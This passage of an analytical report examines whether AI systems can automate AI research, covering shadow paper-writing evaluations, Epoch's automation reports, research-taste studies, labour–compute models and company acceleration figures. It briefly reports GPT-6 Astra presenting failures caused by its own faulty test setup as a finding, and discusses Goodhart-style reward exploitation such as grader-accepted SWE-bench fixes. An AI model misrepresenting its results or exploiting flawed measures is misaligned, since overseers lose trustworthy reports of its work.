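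They then repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the AI worker stopped early, the scaffold had another copy of the model review the paper, then passed the review to the AI worker and set it going again. GPT-5.6 Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of it went on testing one hypothesis after another, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The AI worker found and used a real dataset in which the data had shifted away from the training examples, which the Opus runs had almost entirely failed to do. But its experiments were again too small to be conclusive, and the paper again reported a negative result and contributed nothing new.

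This rerun makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone explains the failures. It used a different model from a different company and made the opposite mistake with the budget, yet the research failed in the same way. But it was only one run, on a question that had already gone badly once, and Kirgis and colleagues spent much less effort adapting the second scaffold.

### How much two papers can show

Before the experiment, the twelve collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that an AI worker's paper would get at least a weak accept. If that was right, two papers would both be rejected 49% of the time, so the scores alone should hardly have changed their minds. Two failures out of two are compatible with a success rate as high as about 78%. The logs are better evidence, because the same pattern of early commitment and small claims appeared in all five runs, including the pilots.

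However, the people who interpreted the logs were mostly sceptics. The core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, is known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, and one member, Stephan Rabanser, co-wrote the original TabPFN paper. The team discloses both facts, has published the reviews and much of the raw material, and wants people who disagree with it to join the core team for later evaluations. It also reported that the AI workers' engineering and honesty were better than expected, which counts in its favour. A team with the opposite views might still have concluded from the same logs that the AI workers were two capable assistants who needed one conversation with a supervisor on the first day.

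The rejections also aren't a direct comparison with people, because no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days. The original papers took months and used far more chip time. NeurIPS also rejects most papers that people submit, and the two original papers were only submissions. A good researcher new to tabular models might also have produced a poor paper in a week. She would probably have known it was poor and asked for more time, but that is a guess, since the evaluation didn't test people.

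### Later models

Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model when the results came out in August 2026. Kirgis and colleagues could not use the strongest one, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan further evaluations with Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a larger set of papers.

Results on other kinds of work suggest that newer models could do noticeably better. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and data analysis, at least as well as a paid professional, as judged by people. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Opus 4.8 met this standard on 8.3% of projects and Fable 5 on 15.8%, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the index was released. These projects come with a client's instructions, so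 they test the quality of finished work more than the ability to choose what to do.

By November 2026 Anthropic had released Fable 5.2. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which the model directed more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and built a working operating system from an empty folder. The model has presumably got better at managing long projects, so poor awareness of resources and instruction drift may already be less of a problem. But building an operating system is an engineering project with a clear standard of success. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* mentions a more relevant trial, in which the business professor Ethan Mollick asked the model to do original academic research. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, but that is one user's overall impression, without a comparison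 or independent grading of the research.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

The Epoch Automation Reports give more systematic evidence about recent models. They grew out of an earlier trial, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave AI systems some of his own tasks and the systems failed all of them. The newer reports use a wider set of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch grades the results against a list of requirements that sets out the standards it applies to its employees.

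*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. At 65%, somebody has to find and correct the mistakes, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

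The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had difficulty turning them into experiments that someone could run. While testing other models in one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do.

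This closely resembles the mistake the researcher avoided in the near-copies project. Astra had a result that looked meaningful and didn't check whether its own test had produced it. Astra is also newer and much more capable than Opus 4.8, and a different organisation evaluated it, so the weakness that Kirgis and colleagues described probably isn't limited to their two questions.

It is hard to tell from the average of 65% how close the models are to automating these tasks. They may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, in which case the rest will take longer. But a modest improvement could also greatly increase the number of tasks they complete in full. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently, it would complete the whole task about 1% of the time at 65% per requirement, and about 60% of the time at 95%. Epoch has already dropped a simple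 chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including the two in its title. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest general scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So the new generation of models still had a gap between test scores and acceptable work.

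Epoch studies AI but doesn't build it, and some of its requirements, such as house style, have nothing to do with building better models. A capable newcomer might fail some of them too. The reports are therefore better evidence of a general gap between AI performance on scored tasks and on professional work than of a gap specific to AI research.

### What a larger shadow evaluation would have to show

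A larger shadow evaluation could fill most of these gaps. It might take questions from 20 unpublished papers instead of two, and give each question to both an AI worker and a competent researcher who is new to it, with the same six days and compute. Either could report finding nothing worth publishing. An editor would rewrite all the papers in one style, and outside experts would grade them without knowing who wrote which. The original authors could then check the details.

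Testing on 20 papers would give informative results. If the AI workers failed on all 20, their true success rate would be unlikely to exceed about 14%. If the human newcomers also failed on nearly all of them, the evaluation would mainly show that six days is too short.

Sceptics should change their minds if the AI workers' papers were as good as the newcomers', particularly if the logs recorded AI workers recognising a weak test or abandoning a bad approach without a reviewer's prompting. Such decisions would also count against Narayanan's prediction, because nobody would have written them down as tasks. Lambert could still hold that the leading researchers would have done better, and a comparison with newcomers who had six days wouldn't test that claim.

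Another set of rejections would not be enough to persuade proponents. Clark expects fairly uncreative AI systems to improve themselves through engineering, and Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. So some of the 20 questions should come from AI company projects that later improved a model. If AI workers failed on those questions while human newcomers made progress, and the gap stayed about the same over two or three generations of models whose scores on automatically graded tasks kept rising, it would be hard to keep using those scores to forecast when AI workers will replace researchers. If the gap shrank with each generation, the sceptics could dispute only the timing.

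## Can AI systems learn to choose worthwhile research directions?

In the shadow evaluations, people supplied the questions. Researchers at an AI company usually have to find their own, and they think of far more than they can test. They therefore need research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are likely to prove valuable before testing them. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Research Preference Models* that evaluations can take days of chip time, so AI agents can already propose many more solutions than there is compute to test.

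People seem to have chosen the research directions at AI companies so far. A METR assessment of four frontier companies, covering February and March 2026, found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions (cited in Kanke, 2026, *rTaste*).

### Picking one idea out of a hundred

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much taste can be worth. Suppose the true values of research ideas follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher rates n ideas and can afford to test only her favourite. Let r be the correlation between her ratings and the true values, so that r = 1 means perfect judgement and r = 0 means guessing. On average, the idea she picks has a value of

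r × E[M]

where E[M] is the expected maximum of n random draws from the same distribution. Her favourite has a rating E[M] standard deviations above the mean, on average, and an idea's expected true value is r times its rating.

| Number of ideas | Expected maximum | Value of the choice, r = 0.3 | Value of the choice, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
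| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 2.31 |
| 2,000,000 | 5.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

A researcher with r = 0.6 and 100 ideas does as well as one with r = 0.3 and two million. The expected quality of the best idea rises very slowly with the number of ideas, so having more of them is a poor substitute for judging them well. An AI company could probably generate two million proposals, but the calculation holds only if they are independent, and copies of one model tend to produce similar ones.

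In most tests of taste, a judge picks the better of two ideas. Under the same assumptions, a judge with r = 0.6 chooses correctly between two random ideas about 70% of the time, and a judge with r = 0.3 about 60%. A difference of ten percentage points on such a test can therefore matter a lot.

Ideas may also differ in value much more than a normal distribution allows. Suppose each extra standard deviation of quality multiplies an idea's value by about 2.7. The better judge's choice from 100 ideas is then worth about 3.9 times the average idea, and the weaker judge's about twice the average. The better judge still does better, but most of the value lies in a few exceptional ideas, and an overall correlation may not show whether a judge can recognise them. Someone who is good at sorting ordinary proposals might reject an exceptional one because it looks odd.

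Small preliminary tests make taste less important. Suppose the researcher can run a small trial of each of the 100 ideas, and the results have a correlation of 0.6 with the ideas' true values and errors independent of her own. If values are again normally distributed, and each judge combines her ratings with the trial results, the weaker judge gets an idea worth 1.58 and the better judge gets one worth 1.82. The gap falls from 0.75 to 0.24. The importance of taste therefore depends on how informative small experiments are, and sceptics and proponents disagree about that too.

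### Why taste may be hard to train

Reinforcement learning works well for coding because a model can write a function and run tests that show within seconds whether it works. A research direction may take months to produce a result. Even then the result is hard to learn from, because it may reflect a bug or luck rather than the quality of the idea. It would take roughly 180 comparisons between directions with known outcomes to tell reliably whether a judge picks the better one 70% of the time or 60%. If each comparison required two large training runs, no company could afford them. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes the same difficulty as a "lack of clear learning and evaluation signals".

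Small models give quicker feedback, but an AI worker that trained only on small experiments might just become very good at predicting small experiments.

In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer and a fellow research assistant identify taste as the main bottleneck to faster research. They argue that it is difficult to build environments for training AI to come up with research ideas, because nobody can replay the history of a field inside one and see where a different choice would have led. They have no data of their own on this, and their most useful evidence comes from a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, which compares an AI agent to a robot picking apples. The robot clears the low branches easily but can't reach the high ones. As of March 2026, agents could find improvements to frontier algorithms worth about one week of professional labour, but running an agent twice did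 not produce two weeks' worth.

This is good evidence that cheap labour has diminishing returns, but weaker evidence about research taste. The agents might be missing the harder-to-reach results because they choose poor directions, or because they can't carry out the more difficult ones.

Taste also goes out of date. A researcher's sense of what will work comes from the experiments she has seen, and a trick that helped models in 2023 may be useless or already built in by 2026. Human researchers keep seeing new results, but a model's parameters usually stay fixed after release. An AI worker therefore starts each project with what it learned in training and whatever notes its scaffold provides.

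Notes can pass on facts, such as which experiment failed and why, but they may be a poor way to pass on judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Some models also got examples of the researchers' past preferences. The examples helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5, and models often used them to form crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. A new doctoral student might do the same at first, but most would probably have better reasons for their predictions by the end of the year.

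### The Goodhart Singularity

If a company gets around slow feedback by training its AI workers on a measure that is quick to calculate, it runs into Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies this to recursive self-improvement. He argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and practice requires problems with real outcomes. For most work, AI companies have only descriptions and advice, which he compares to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He argues that simulations can't fill the gap, because AI systems can't mark their own attempts at a task they don't yet understand. He concludes that AI systems that improved themselves inside a data centre would get higher and higher test scores and appear to approach superintelligence, without becoming much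 more capable outside the data centre.

Reed gives the example of misleading scores on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software bugs. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accepted.

Reed grants that AI systems may automate AI research, but he doubts that general superintelligence would quickly follow. His argument is weaker when applied to AI research, because an AI company has the records of its own experiments and can watch customers use its models. It has much less evidence about which drone design would help Ukraine most.

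Still, the same problem can arise when AI workers choose research directions. It would arise in the near-copies project, for example, if a company used the contaminated test as a reward. Having more proposals can make the problem worse. Most proposals might get a roughly accurate score, while one in ten thousand happens to exploit a flaw in the measure and gets an enormous score. A company with 100 proposals would probably have none of these, but a company with two million would have about 200, and they would fill the top of its list. The table above doesn't account for this because it assumes that the judge's errors follow a normal distribution.

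Citation counts are an imperfect measure of a research idea's value. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes training a judge model to predict which of two papers gets relatively more citations, then using the judge to reward a second model for proposing ideas. Citations contain some information about value, but scientists also cite papers because the topic is fashionable, the authors are famous or the dataset is convenient. *TastyBench* was an early attempt to measure the taste of language models, and its developers came to suspect that citations were a flawed proxy. A model rewarded for predicted citations might learn to propose whatever the field is already excited about, which would be more useful to an ambitious academic than to a company looking for an idea its competitors have missed.

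Reed considers the reply that AI researchers could invent a method of continual learning, which would let models keep learning from experience after training. A model could then acquire good taste on the job. He answers that the researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. That seems right, but customers bring AI companies such problems every day, so this requirement would probably slow progress, not block it permanently.

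### Pooled experience, pilot experiments and trained judges

Proponents can reply that people also learn research taste from slow feedback, and that AI workers could get much more of that feedback. A human researcher works on only a few projects a year. A company could train one model on the records of every experiment its staff and AI workers have run, including unpublished failures, and every copy of the model would then have that experience. METR's apple-picking result doesn't rule this out. Two copies with the same ability will compete to find the same ideas, but training on what both of them tried might produce a model that can find harder ones.

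Sharing written proposals has not achieved anything like this. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had populations of AI agents propose research and measured how much of what scientists published in 2026 the proposals anticipated. In machine learning systems, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.99% when each had a topic to work on, and 2.30% when they could also read the proposals and research records of earlier agents. In code generation they scored 1.81% either way. Human papers, compared with one another, scored 13.56% and 11.25% respectively. But pooled experience should help mainly when it includes results, and nobody had carried out the earlier agents' ideas, so the later agents could not learn which ones worked.

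Preliminary experiments have slightly improved AI agents' choices about what to pursue. Foster and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, built models that predict which of an agent's candidate solutions is most promising. Using these predictions to choose candidates raised the agent's average score on a set of machine learning research tasks from 0.684 to 0.711. Letting the predictor also run small pilot experiments raised it to 0.729. The gains are modest and the tasks are scored automatically, but the results suggest that AI workers can use small experiments to make up for some of the judgement they lack.

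The most promising reply is that judging ideas may be easier to learn than inventing them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways to get a model to break its safety rules, and recorded which one performed better in experiments people had run. Without special training, the leading models of the time did no better than chance at predicting the winner. A system that combined a search tool with a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 such pairs picked the better method in 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

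Wen and colleagues also compared the system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs about language models. Five people with relevant experience voted on each pair. The system got 64.4% right (29 pairs) and the researchers 48.9% (22 pairs). Counting only the best researcher on each topic raised the human score to 60% (27 pairs). The researchers spent about nine minutes on each prediction, and 45 pairs are too few to show that the system had better judgement than the best of them. The result does show that competent people can be very bad at these predictions. If choosing research directions is mostly a matter of predicting which method will score higher, human judgement may not be very hard to match.

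Choosing a worthwhile research direction probably takes more than predicting which of two ideas will work better. Each pair came from a single paper, whose authors had already chosen the problem and the tests. Papers also tend to report that their own method won, so a model could get many pairs right by recognising that method. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy did not depend much on which idea was newer, which is reassuring. On 35 unpublished ideas, where a model could not rely on patterns in published papers, accuracy was 63.6%. That is better than chance, but the estimate is rough because there were so few ideas.

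The experiment partly supports the worry that taste goes out of date. The same training raised the score of GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in 2021, from 45% to only 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 did better partly because its training data included recent research, although it was also a generally stronger model. If they are right, a company would have to keep retraining the models it uses to judge ideas. This seems feasible, since Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that models with only 8 billion parameters could outperform frontier models on similar comparisons after training.

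### How AI choices compare with human ones

Comparisons so far suggest that AI systems do best when someone has already chosen the problem. The most impressive results come from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a set of eight tasks representative of frontier AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each task to at least two of their 24 human experts and used the best attempt as the baseline. They measure "experimental taste" by how much compute a researcher needs when running experiments one after another. A researcher who matches the expert's score with half the compute has twice the expert's taste.

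By this measure, the taste of frontier models doubled about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since, a rate of 16-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the recent doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, so the yearly improvement could be from about 5-fold to more than 100-fold. Even a 5-fold improvement would be rapid, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that judgement can't be trained at all. Jaffe and Sherburn say that taste also includes choosing interesting problems, which TasteVal doesn't test. They have not released the tasks, which keeps them out of training data but makes the results harder to check.

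The best-known comparison of models' and researchers' choices from inside an AI company comes from Anthropic. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic picked a moment when the researcher took a detour that sent the work off course for a while. It showed various Claude models everything up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

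Anthropic selected these 129 moments because the researcher had not chosen well, so a model with equal judgement would still look better than the researcher. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't an even one. In a footnote, it reports that on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% rates both held for Mythos Preview, about two-thirds of researchers' decisions would have to be detours for the model to match them overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models faced the same situations. It suggests that Claude got better at noticing where an investigation could go wrong, although a judge from the same family of models may favour suggestions that resemble its own.

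These were also decisions about the next step in an investigation that somebody had already judged worthwhile. TASTE comes closer to the choice of direction. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. To get pairs of proposals with a clear winner, Baig and colleagues kept only those where one researcher had rated the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about both ratings. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on the resulting 92 pairs.

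Baig and colleagues report that the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance. Some of the models' mistakes look easy to correct. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' choices, and the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Fable 5 agreed 69% of the time on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

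TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and nobody has run the experiments to see which proposals were better. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion may have helped them see real differences in quality, or it may only have brought their opinions closer together. Their low initial agreement and the poor predictions of the 25 researchers in Wen's study make it doubtful that ordinary researchers have a large advantage over AI systems in judging other people's ideas. The few dozen leading researchers may be much better, but none of these studies tested them.

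AI systems seem weakest when they must come up with the research direction themselves. Kanke gave seven recent papers on language models to six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and asked for five small experiments inspired by each paper. The models predicted the results of their experiments and ranked the experiments, and a separate AI worker then attempted all 415. Three AI auditors judged the results.

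The models produced many reasonable ideas. The auditors and two further AI judges rated 194 of the experiments as sound, valuable and new, though only 73 of these were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of a mathematical argument in the paper's appendix, whether they worked alone or in teams.

The models were less good at picking their best ideas. A model's first choice matched the auditors' top choice 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the model had written first worked about as well, and models tended to write the obvious experiments first. They also ranked safe experiments higher. A model's first choice passed the threshold the model had set for it 47% of the time, compared with 29% for its last choice. The AI workers in the shadow evaluations similarly retreated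 from promising hypotheses to claims they could defend. Kanke did not compare the models with human researchers, and the auditors were AI systems that may share the models' preferences, so we can't tell whether people would have ranked their own experiments better.

IdeaTaste does compare AI agents with human scientists. Zhong and colleagues had agents running on six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the research literature of four fields up to the end of 2025. Another model compared the proposals with papers that scientists published in the first eight months of 2026, using features such as the problem, the approach and the research plan. Matches on rarer features counted for more. On average, the proposals matched the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. The agents often found the same problems as the scientists but seldom the same approaches.

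Making the populations up to 17 times larger did not close the gap, much as we would expect from the selection example when ideas are added without better judgement. A proposal that matches no human paper might be an opportunity that everyone else has missed. To check, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review AI proposals and human papers without telling them which were which. The experts thought the AI proposals less likely to succeed than the human papers, and rated the proposals that resembled no human paper lowest.

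That is the most direct evidence for the sceptics, but it has two weaknesses. Scientists writing in the summer of 2026 could read papers published that spring, while the agents only had access to literature up to December. And at least four of the six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, were small or inexpensive. In Kanke's experiment, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the experiments that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper, so the choice of model matters.

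Anthropic suggests that taste may be "just another AI capability", which AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as they did the ability to explain jokes. The results on fixed problems fit this prediction. Nobody has comparable measurements over time for choosing problems, so we can't tell how quickly the gap between AI systems and human researchers is closing, or whether it is closing at all.

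### Giving people and AI workers the same budget

Kanke proposes a test that gives an AI agent and human researchers equal, fixed research budgets to divide among their own experiments. An AI company could run a version that also measures judgement separately from invention.

First, the company would collect 100 ideas from its researchers and AI workers and remove the names. Leading researchers and AI workers would rate every idea in advance. The company would then run all of them, including the ones everybody disliked, to measure r for each group. With 100 ideas, the standard error of each correlation would be between 0.06 and 0.09, small enough to tell 0.6 from 0.3. A trial on a model a hundred times the size of the one in the NanoGPT speedrun costs roughly $10,000, so all 100 would cost about $1 million. Both groups could then study the results and rate a second set of ideas, which would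 show how much each had learned from experience.

Next, each group would get the same compute and three months to work on whatever it thought would lead to a better model. Testers would then try the results on a much larger model, without knowing which group had produced them.

If the AI workers' ratings were as accurate as the leading researchers', and their own projects improved the large model as much, sceptics would have little reason to think that taste will keep people ahead. If the AI workers judged ideas well but came up with worse ones, the company would still need people to propose directions, though perhaps fewer to choose between them. If the AI workers' r stayed near 0.3 from one generation of models to the next while their TasteVal scores kept doubling, getting better at running experiments on a given problem would not be making them better at finding problems.

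## Does AI research labour make AI progress faster?

AI workers could speed up AI progress without choosing research directions. If they take an hour to write code that used to take days, the people who choose the directions get their results sooner. But progress may speed up much less than the work does, because AI may help with only some of the work, extra experiments need compute, and good ideas may become harder to find. Only the first of these limits bears directly on the sceptical thesis.

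### Faster coding in a ten-day project

Amdahl's law, which Lambert cites as a source of friction, also applies to single projects. Suppose a researcher spends five days of a ten-day project writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, it takes half a day, and the whole project takes 5.5 days, which is 1.8 times as fast. If coding had taken eight of the ten days, the project would take 2.8 days and be 3.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make the first project only twice as fast and the second only five times as fast.

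A better AI worker might also take over the remaining days' work if the researcher spends them puzzling over a strange result, but no worker can help much if she spends them waiting for a model to finish training. She can start another project while she waits, though, so a company's total output may grow by more than the amount calculated for one project.

Checking the AI system's work can also use up some of the time saved. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering, so a rising score may reflect progress on the part of the project that is already fast.

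### A hundred times the labour with the same compute

Economists often use a constant-elasticity formula to describe how two inputs combine. With equal weights on labour and compute, it is:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here R is effective research input, L is labour from people or AI, and E is the compute available for experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. It is low if researchers learn almost nothing without running another experiment, and high if they can often replace an experiment with careful thought.

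In these examples, L and E both start at 1, and L then rises to 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so R rises to 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 2. With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E, so R rises to 10. The table shows how many times effective research input grows in these and other cases.

| Labour, with compute unchanged | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
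|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times as much | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, shown in the first column, no amount of labour can more than double the research input, which is the same limit Amdahl's law gives for a project that is half coding. Patel, in a passage quoted by Noahpinion, expects each automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it works about ten times as fast and never stops. Fifty times the labour would almost double research input at an elasticity of 0.5, but would multiply it by seven at an elasticity of 1.

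Nobody knows how easily research labour can replace compute. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity of substitution from how AI companies' use of staff and compute changed with the relative prices of the two. They found that labour could replace compute fairly easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another, which assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive. Company headcounts are also a poor guide to the number of researchers, and the data come from a time when AI workers did little research.

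Experiments use a large share of AI companies' compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. But the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5 and AI labour is already abundant, research input grows almost as fast as compute, because labour is no longer the constraint.

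The elasticity also depends partly on the quality of the workers. The researcher in the near-copies project got a useful answer from two small models because she noticed that the test was faulty. A worse researcher might have needed ten more runs. So when a company is short of compute, the underlying problem may be poor judgement about how to use it.

### Harder ideas

Cunningham and colleagues measure progress in AI software by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. They assume it has tripled each year, but they estimate that research effort, meaning staff and compute for experiments, has grown at the same rate. Researchers have therefore needed more and more effort to keep progress at a steady pace.

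If that pattern continued, a one-off doubling of research effort would speed up progress only temporarily, because researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner. AI software would end up about twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been. If efficiency triples every year, that gain equals about seven and a half months of progress. To sustain the faster pace, a company would have to keep increasing research effort faster than it did before.

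According to Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. A company of excellent human researchers would face the same difficulty.

It can be hard to tell whether the ideas are harder to find or the researchers are weaker. METR estimated the cost of human work on the NanoGPT speedrun by interviewing two of its most active contributors and by asking a model to judge the effort behind each record. The Decoder reports that both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that didn't work. METR then gave six AI models a script that people had already improved 78 times, with up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions. At the average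 human rate, $10,000 of labour would buy a speedup of about 4%, though probably less at that late stage. The models may have been poor researchers, or there may have been little left to find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research to picking apples, and the second explanation would mean that few were left on the low branches.

Many software improvements are also useful only with more compute. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues finds that, for initial training, algorithmic efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the methods inherently work better at large scale, AI workers could invent improvements that their company doesn't yet have the compute to use. But the difference may have arisen because researchers had growing amounts of compute and looked for methods that suited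 larger models. In that case, researchers with a fixed amount might find methods that don't need more.

### The companies' own figures

The best-known figures measure how much code AI writes. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's merged code (code the company has accepted into its shared software), up from less than 5% before the preview release of Claude Code. This figure doesn't show whether projects finished earlier.

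In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code as before the company had coding agents. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". One reason is that AI systems can write long programs where a person would write short ones, and can write programs nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Anthropic also found that in late 2025 Claude's code was somewhat worse than its staff's.

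Another approach is to survey staff. In March, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that Claude Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true figure is a bit lower, because METR has found that developers tend to overestimate their gains from AI. METR's trial of early-2025 tools, in which developers took longer when they used AI, is now out of date, but it is still a reason to be careful with self-reports.

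Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. If a researcher uses AI to make a chart in ten minutes instead of two hours, but would not have made it without AI, the time saved is much greater than the value gained. Cunningham and colleagues report the survey's result as a productivity gain of 1.4 to 2 times, well below what Anthropic's employees report. Anthropic's staff had better models, so both groups may be right.

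The share of research that Claude "leads", which was 26% in August, is a better guide to whether Claude speeds up AI progress than a count of code. But that share could rise to 100% without progress getting any faster, if people spent as long supervising Claude as they used to spend doing the work.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern working under human direction. Naam reports that, in OpenAI's own data, its models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time on tasks a person would finish in less than 15 minutes. This doesn't refute the claim, since an intern may need help and still be useful, but it does mean that researchers spend time helping the models as well as using their results.

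OpenAI's researchers evidently find AI help worthwhile. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August, a rate of about $150,000 per working year. Most of the increase came after July, when Willison guesses employees got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures measure only how much AI the researchers use, and researchers who don't pay the bill may run agents on jobs of little value.

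### The acceleration at Anthropic

A more direct measure of AI progress is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, includes unreleased models, and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking everything into account, METR thinks that progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as it used to be, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

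Earlier estimates were lower. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic's system cards gave a speedup of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, the latter still short of a doubling. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku estimate because it covers newer, unreleased models. From public models alone, one could still argue that progress stepped up once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Ajeya Cotra reads the new report as showing that Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

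METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress came from AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have made that progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is now also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Earlier in 2026, Todd thought that Mythos might owe its abilities to an unusually large training run that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

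METR admits several weaknesses. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers also disagreed with each other. Outsiders can't check the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

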